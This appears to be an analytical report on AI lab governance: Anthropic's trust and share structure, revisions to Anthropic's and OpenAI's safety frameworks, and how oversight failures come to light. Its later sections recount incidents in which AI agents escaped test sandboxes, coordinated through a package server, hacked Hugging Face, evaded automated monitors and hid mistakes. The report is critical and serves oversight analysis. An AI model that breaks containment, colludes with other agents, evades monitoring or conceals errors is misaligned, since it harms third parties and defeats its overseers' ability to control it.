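The founders might instead try to take away the trust's powers. Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave stockholders two ways to approve a change to the Class T terms. AI Lab Watch obtained the certificate from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds, which rose in November 2025. In the table, preferred stock means the shares with special rights that investors bought in funding rounds, and Series A was an early round.

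| Requirement | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First route: three groups must each approve | | |
| – founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75 per cent |
| – Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50 per cent |
| – other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75 per cent |
| Second route: all general votes together, excluding the trust's | 75 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Board approval, needed on either route | 75 per cent of directors | 75 per cent of directors |

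The rule in the last row protected the trust better than the others. On a board of five, 75 per cent meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three, a change needed the support of at least two of them. On a board of seven, the same rule would require six votes, and any two directors could block a change.

The trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when AI Lab Watch examined the certificate, has its own rules. AI Lab Watch worried that stockholders might use those rules to get around the certificate. Morley and colleagues report that both documents and the other main contracts use the same procedures for important amendments, which is somewhat reassuring. The trustees and stockholders can agree to a change together. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree to a change with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders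 can also act without the trustees' consent, an arrangement Anthropic calls a "failsafe".

The failsafe has a reasonable purpose. The trustees choose their own successors, so without it a group that had lost its judgement could stay in power indefinitely. But it would also let investors remove a trust whose caution was costing them money.

The old formula almost certainly changed with the listing, because it counts preferred stock and the listed company's shares are all common stock. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the Class T terms, but does not give the required majorities. The filing also covers the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. They would, however, answer to different people for how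 they did so.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, claims in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's own people can end the trust's majority on the board. If he is right, the majority lasts only as long as they tolerate it.

The founders could not have done this alone under the old certificate. The first route needed investors' consent. The second needed 85 per cent of the votes, and the founders' new 50.1 per cent would have left them 34.9 points short. Class A has the other 49.9 points, so they would have needed about 70 per cent of its votes. Their own Class A shares would have supplied some of these. They hold about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, out of roughly 13 billion Anthropic shares of all kinds. Unless employees held a very large part of the rest, the founders would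 still have needed outside investors' votes.

Mowshowitz's claim can therefore be right only if the listed company has a different rule, and the new Class E share is the most likely source of one. Class E lets employees vote only on limited matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes it as a tie-breaker on some issues. If changing the trust is one of those issues, and approval by Classes F and E is enough, he is right about the stockholder vote. The trust would then be easier to overrule than before the listing, because investors would have lost their part in the decision.

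The trust's four directors might still be able to block an amendment to the certificate, because Delaware normally lets stockholders vote on one only after the directors have proposed it. They could not block it if the Class T share's terms let other stockholders end its rights directly. The public description of Class E shows only that employees have a say in something that neither the founders nor the trust can settle alone, which is weaker than Mowshowitz's claim.

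His claim also assumes that employees would side with the founders. OpenAI's staff did side with Altman, but Anthropic's might not if the trustees had published strong evidence that a model was dangerous. If a vote needed the employees' support, the trustees could at least try to persuade them.

### The case for founder control

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the filing as describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020, have stayed together since, and have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Their control protects the company from investors who might demand an early release, and the filing warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict even with their long-term financial interests. Founder control also spreads power among seven people, whereas Mark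 Zuckerberg controls Meta alone.

This is a good argument against control by the stock market, but a less persuasive reason to trust the founders. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that each founder held Class A shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and that together they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. If each gave away 80 per cent, each would still have about $4 billion. The pledge makes personal greed a less likely motive, but a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes the founders support.

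The founders' convictions may matter more than their wealth. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI systems speed up the development of better ones, because Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. He adds that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Founders who believe that a careful company must stay ahead could take large risks without any pressure from investors. The Class F share does not protect against that, so the trust has to.

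### A governance body or a safety body?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised two main worries, that stockholders could enforce the trust agreement against the trustees and that a supermajority could rewrite it. Its author later softened both. In comments under a copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that an independent person had told him the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its rules. He also now considered the amendment threshold "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it. This request is fair because the trust's power depends on the exact wording of its exceptions. However, he changed his mind about the old thresholds, which does not settle whether the listed company's thresholds are reasonable.

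Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its appointments give this view some support. Hastings has run a large company and sat on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, but he is not an AI researcher. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Experienced directors may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they are more likely to depend on Anthropic's staff to interpret test results.

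Anthropic could reply that it never intended the trust to judge individual models. In 2023 it said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks. But the company also called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. That experiment would be most informative if caution became expensive. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, similarly says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

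The trust also has a role in safety work beyond elections. It can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers, which matters because a company might prefer lenient ones. It receives regular safety briefings, and Anthropic has also sent the trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. A trustee who learns of a problem from these can warn the directors while there is still time to act. The trust's role does not include a right to approve the release itself, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

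The trust has a similar role in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in 2026. Anthropic consults the trustees about changes to the policy, but the board approves those changes. Trustees who objected to a weaker policy could replace the directors who had voted for it, but the policy might already be in force by then.

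## Can a developer rewrite the limits it set itself?

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the safety framework that limits them, and each can amend it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model its highest danger rating before updating its framework to set out the safeguards such a model needs.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

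Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns most of the work to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group can recommend one |
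| Approve it | Board of directors | Company leadership |
| Advise or oversee | Long-Term Benefit Trust advises | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees |
| Decide that a model has crossed a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Settle doubtful cases | Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Safety Advisory Group decides which models the framework covers |

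Neither company needs outside consent to amend its framework. The SSC can still halt a release that meets every threshold, so weakening the framework does not reduce the committee's power. Anthropic's trustees have no general power to halt releases. They approve the choice of outside reviewers, and when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already create, both the trustees and the board must approve its risk report.

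A developer can also loosen its limits without amending them, by deciding that a model falls short of a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a junior researcher at the company, a level that would have triggered further duties. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders can check a lenient judgement less easily than an amendment, because an amendment at least leaves two texts to compare.

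### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version with this pledge, said that if the safeguards weren't ready, the company would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could not protect them from theft. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the company's security was good enough.

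Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 requires a delay only for a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Even then, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk of catastrophe better than Anthropic has. For less capable models, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones, but it no longer promises to stop if they prove too weak.

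Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. So Anthropic was not quite accurate when it wrote in the new policy that the old one had committed it to safeguards regardless of what other developers did.

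The new policy mainly changes what Anthropic must do when the evidence about rivals is unclear. The old policy required it to stop unless it could point to a reckless rival, while the new one allows it to continue unless it can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals are all careful. Developers keep much of their work secret, so the evidence will often be unclear.

Anthropic's duty to delay when ahead is also limited, because it applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and delaying shortens that lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and its rivals kept up their pace, the duty would last six months at most.

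Under the 2025 rules, the board had to approve the change after consulting the trustees. Neither the new policy nor its change log records what the trustees advised. The public had no chance to comment, because Anthropic (2026) announced the policy on the day it took effect. The company had promised to publish changes before they took effect, but under the new text it may publish them on the same day. It also used to tell the board and the trustees of a decision to deploy a model before acting on it. Now it promises to inform them promptly after its two decision makers approve a risk report.

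Anthropic took on new duties in return. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and admit when it thinks a model poses a significant danger, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted version. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. These duties make it easier to see what risks Anthropic is taking, but they don't oblige it to stop taking them.

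A pledge to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard. The footnote shows that Anthropic had foreseen competition, so competition alone was not a new discovery that justified the change. Losing the pledge may also matter beyond Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A legislator who wants to require pauses can no longer point to Anthropic as a company that has accepted the duty.

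Anthropic could reply that a promise it might break under pressure is worth little, and that stating its conditions in advance is more honest. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But if it chooses not to pause, outsiders cannot criticise it for breaking a duty. Anthropic was open about the change and gave a serious reason for it, but it removed the duty in the circumstances where it was most likely to constrain the company.

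### A Critical model before a Critical standard

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each field it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

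In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it committed to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified them. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described strengthening its safeguards as more urgent and promised to update the framework, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra*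 (2026) designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any field. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework when it made the designation. OpenAI had expected to have a Critical standard before it had a Critical model, but the model came first. A later update could add the standard, but too late to guide the decisions OpenAI had already made about Astra.

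It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its own rule, because an expectation is weaker than a promise and the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The rule does not require it to publish them first. For Astra, the company used isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It may have regarded these measures as the missing standard, in which case the halt needed to last only until it had settled on them.

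OpenAI also accepted some commercial cost. It warned that the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). However, OpenAI's position is weakened by the fact that it chose the standard when it already had a valuable model waiting and knew which safeguards it could provide in time for the launch.

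In OpenAI's defence, it would have been hard to write a good standard in 2025 for a model nobody had seen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, said the Critical cyber threshold sounded "extremely high", yet a model met the threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it. That speed also shows why the framework needed regular attention. OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year, and in early September the published text still dated from April 2025.

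In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework demands, allows and discourages. The conclusion in their title is right in the sense that OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice and the company can change the framework. But a rule can influence a company without guaranteeing anything. The Critical threshold gave OpenAI a reason to warn the public about Astra and to pause some of its work, though it did not settle how long the pause should last.

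### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The two texts only partly support that description.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | OpenAI must halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | No express duty to halt; OpenAI may continue development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
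| Third-party testing | OpenAI "will" use outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves accounts of how harm could occur; assesses thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations and may propose changes to the document |
| Internal deployment | Includes major new agents that only staff use, and Critical models still in development | Mainly external deployment; internal use in some cases where a model might evade oversight |
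| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |

The difference on third-party testing is smaller than the words "will" and "may" suggest, because OpenAI decides whether the stronger duty applies. The difference on internal deployment is more serious, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests. But the newer document covers smaller disasters and adds the manipulation of public opinion to the list of risks.

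The Preparedness Framework is still in force. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But OpenAI has named the newer document as its official framework under California's law, so the state's penalties for breaking a framework apply to that document. They don't cover the express duty to halt development, which appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

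OpenAI can also change the newer document without anyone else's consent. Several executives may propose an update, and the company's lawyers run the process. The SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary receive material changes "for oversight", which does not clearly include the power to reject them. OpenAI has 30 days to publish its reasons, so a change could be in force for a month before outsiders learn of it.

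### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the original version of OpenAI's framework, made a Preparedness team responsible for keeping the framework up to date. The team was to study and forecast risks, report to the Safety Advisory Group and recommend changes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

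OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added this reply to her article.

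According to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. The disagreement is largely about whether those staff still amount to a Preparedness team. She is concerned that no single team now has an overview of all the subjects. Jain could provide one if she has enough staff, but it is unclear from OpenAI's reply whether she does.

The overview matters because the dangers overlap. OpenAI warned in its Preparedness Framework that a model with strong cyber skills might get past its controls and undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The reported change came about a week before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. There is no public evidence that the change delayed the framework's revision, but it was a bad time for responsibility to be unclear.

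### Telling a correction from an escape

Some amendments are necessary. In 2024, Anthropic stopped having its board approve tests in advance because the best tests changed too often. But the motive for an amendment can be hard to judge. In the same round of changes, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter deadline led to rushed and less reliable tests. That is plausible, but a company that simply wanted fewer tests would have made the same change.

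Holmström's delegation model, with one addition, shows why a rule should be neither permanent nor freely changeable. Suppose the developer's bias is 0.2, so the best cap on risk is 0.8, but the overseer has mistakenly set the cap at 0.5.

- If nobody can change the cap, the overseer's average loss is 0.056, which is worse than having no cap at all.
- If the developer can change the cap freely, it has full discretion, and the loss is 0.040.
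- If a change costs the developer as much as being 0.4 away from its preferred level, the loss is 0.029, the same as under the best cap.

The costly amendment works because the developer uses it only when the right level of risk, t, is above 0.7. In those cases the overseer benefits too, because the developer's choice is only 0.2 too high, while the old cap would be more than 0.2 too low. A cost of the right size can therefore make up for a badly placed cap. But a major release may be worth billions of dollars, so a little bad publicity is unlikely to be enough of a deterrent.

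A waiting period makes it harder for a developer to loosen its own limits. The developer could make its rules stricter at once but wait, say, 60 days before loosening them. California's attorney general already gets 21 days' notice of certain changes at OpenAI, though not of changes to its safety framework. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for notice but no waiting period, so people can object only after a change has taken effect.

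A stronger test would apply the old rule to every model already in training. A company would then gain nothing by changing a rule to release one of those models, and a company that wants to correct a mistaken rule can usually wait for the next model. The old rule might occasionally be so mistaken that applying it causes real harm, and an outside body could then grant an exception.

Published reasons are more useful if the developer also has to explain what the old rule would have required of its current models. In May 2025 Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next level of security prevent theft of its models by sophisticated insiders. It argued that, for biological weapons, the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who could steal it. An expert can assess that argument, but Anthropic did not say in its change log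 whether it could have met the original standard. Without knowing that, outsiders can't judge whether it changed the rule to avoid breaking it.

The most effective safeguard would be to require an outside body's consent, and the natural choices are Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's SSC. They shouldn't have to approve every edit. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, and some of the changes only clarified the wording. Developers could need consent only for changes that weaken a duty, and the outside body could decide which changes do.

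A developer that needs an outside body's permission to weaken a rule has a reason to write vague rules from the start. It could then relax its limits by interpreting them loosely, without proposing an amendment. To prevent this, the outside body would also need to see the test results behind each decision that a model has not crossed a threshold, and have its own experts to examine them.

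## How are decisions beyond a mandate noticed and corrected?

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-documented case of warnings inside an AI developer not reaching the people who could act on them. During an internal test, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators have reconstructed the agents' actions almost minute by minute, but the public knows much less about the people who could have stopped them.

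### Warnings before the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the SSC had no launch to halt.

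OpenAI supervised the tests lightly from the start. It turned off safeguards used in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also ran the tests without chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), such monitoring already covered many training runs and most use of coding agents inside the company. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

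Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. A longer version of the article, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, adds that the executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

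If this account is right, the executives probably acted within their authority. The rule in OpenAI's certificate against considering stockholders' returns when deciding safety issues applies only to directors, so a safety decision that never reaches the board can still depend on a launch date.

### Who let the tests continue?

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and such notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained whom the team told. The training continued, either because someone decided that it should or because nobody thought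 that what the team saw required a decision.

The next chance came a month later. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and the following day a security tool flagged a search for open connections inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call response staff nevertheless advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

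By the time of that advice, the agents were probing OpenAI's own network, which was not one of their assigned targets. The advice may have seemed reasonable because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computer systems. OpenAI's report doesn't name the person who received it. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves or could only recommend stopping it.

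Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and brought up a rebuilt version. On 6 July they told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and soon after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again.

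The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They saw a software flaw and patched it. One team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had described it on 27 June. Anyone who combined these reports would have seen that the agents kept finding ways to cooperate and get out. OpenAI already had the information it needed to keep the tests off, but that information hadn't reached the leaders.

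OpenAI has not identified who approved restarting the tests, the most important human decision in the affair. In its improvement plan, it promises to clarify "decision rights", including who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. That suggests these rights were unclear in July.

### Discovery, and what the board knew

Between 10 and 13 July the agents used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that might help them with their test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

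On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged odd use of Artifactory credentials. The investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation and had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

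As Not For Private Gain stresses, OpenAI recognised its part in the attack only after the victim had gone public. But the company's own monitoring raised the alert of 19 July, so it would probably have discovered the agents in its network anyway. Hugging Face's evidence made it possible to connect the two investigations within a day.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public notice that the SSC was overseeing the review, so the committee must have known by 21 July. Not For Private Gain point out that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. If it knew in June and let the tests continue, it needs better judgement or more expert help, but if it knew nothing, OpenAI needs a rule requiring staff to tell it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the dates on which it informed the committee.

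On 26 August, OpenAI published a report, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, published an independent one of 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the repairs after the crash.

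In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) rightly complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Readers can follow the agents' thoughts as they argue over whether an attack is allowed, but can't learn why staff let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that early signals could have led to a faster response, and it was still reviewing its procedures when the reports came out.

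### Other cases, and three kinds of failure

The agents plainly went beyond their instructions, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI did. A developer's staff can act without a required approval, stretch a mandate beyond its natural meaning, or stay within their authority but supervise badly. The Hugging Face incident was mainly bad supervision, because nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff needed permission from anyone outside management to run or restart the tests. They arguably also stretched their mandate after 27 June, since permission to run a test in isolation doesn't obviously cover continuing it once the isolation has failed.

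On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Not For Private Gain attributes the break-ins to an accident that left the models without a sandbox. Anthropic's mistake was more basic than OpenAI's, because its models met no barriers while OpenAI's agents had to defeat some, though the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was more serious. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records.

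OpenAI's agents also reached US government websites without permission. DT Next counts about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into organisations, tried to, or misbehaved in other ways, such as hiding their mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected. These incidents, too, look like a failure of supervision. A government that doesn't detect an agent's intrusion itself still depends on the developer to report it promptly.

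In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to review such tests first, but it had not reviewed this one. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's history of OpenAI, the nonprofit's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the matter. When a former OpenAI employee made the story public in 2024, Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it.

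In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's instructions by someone who had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions and to prevent staff from changing them without review, but it didn't name the person. If that person had the authority to waive the review, the change was authorized, though still a bad decision.

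| Case | Kind of failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Supervision; arguably a stretched mandate after 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring, together with the victim's evidence |
| OpenAI's agents on government websites | Supervision | Probably the company's review of past activity |
| Anthropic's tests | Supervision | The company's own investigation |
| Microsoft's test in India | Missing approval | An employee who spoke to a director |
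| xAI's change to Grok | Missing approval, on the company's account | Users |

None of these cases is a clear example of a stretched mandate. Stretched mandates may still be common, because a generous reading of a rule does not show up in a log, and usually only the staff who apply the rule can notice it.

### Which channels work?

Automatic monitoring found signs of trouble at OpenAI three times, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The first time, the monitoring worked but staff misjudged what it had found. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors is false. Responders therefore have to judge only whether the alert is true, whereas in June staff considered whether the activity was bad enough to stop. This makes it harder for a tired engineer to justify letting the activity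 continue. The new rule would have applied in June only if someone had rated that alert severe enough.

Agents can also evade automated monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood found the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. More capable agents may learn to hide from people too, but for now a person reading the records may notice what the agents have hidden from the software.

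Internal auditors, who check past conduct and are independent of the managers concerned, could do this reading regularly. Their audits usually come too late to prevent harm, but they can find what the alerts missed if the records survive. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory in July wiped the message board as a side effect, but the responders had already preserved the old system's storage.

Victims have a strong motive to investigate and no reason to protect the developer, but they see only the harm that reaches them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records so that independent researchers could work out what had happened, according to *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026). Outside investigators can find what a victim can't see, although those invited by the developer can look only where it lets them.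 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner) reports that people believed one or two agents had carried out the attack until METR put the number at about 700.

Outsiders who find a problem may be ignored. Independent security researchers told reporters that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded them. OpenAI says it acted immediately. Journalists were able to report the two employees' ignored warnings and the hallway conversation about Microsoft's test only because insiders were willing to talk. Staff are often the only people who know about a decision before it causes harm, so how a company treats employees who speak to outsiders affects almost every other way of noticing and correcting such decisions.

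### The dismissal of three safety employees

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s first report, in which unnamed sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

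The three replied on 8 October in a letter to the SSC, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press and give an account of each dismissal:

- Korbak dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing its policies for an investigation without precedent, and tried to follow them as they stood.
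- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

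Korbak also said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the breach went beyond what the letter described, that the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so and forgives mistakes made in good faith. They gave no details because they prefer to keep employment matters private. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over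 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company spoke of a pattern of violations but did not link the dismissals to METR, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in person.

There is some evidence on OpenAI's side. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. If OpenAI punished criticism alone, it would have had hundreds of easier targets. But this doesn't answer the narrower charge about contact with outside safety organisations, because a company might tolerate complaints from its staff and still object to their giving outsiders the facts needed to check its conduct.

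Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is accurate without the evidence. Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to discourage people from speaking up whatever happened, and this seems right. An employee who is deciding whether to tell METR about a bad decision knows that OpenAI dismissed the people who dealt with METR, but doesn't know what they did. OpenAI says it dismissed the three under clear policies, but according to the letter, at least some of those policies were still being developed. Both positions are reasons to write down what staff may share, with whom, and who can approve it.

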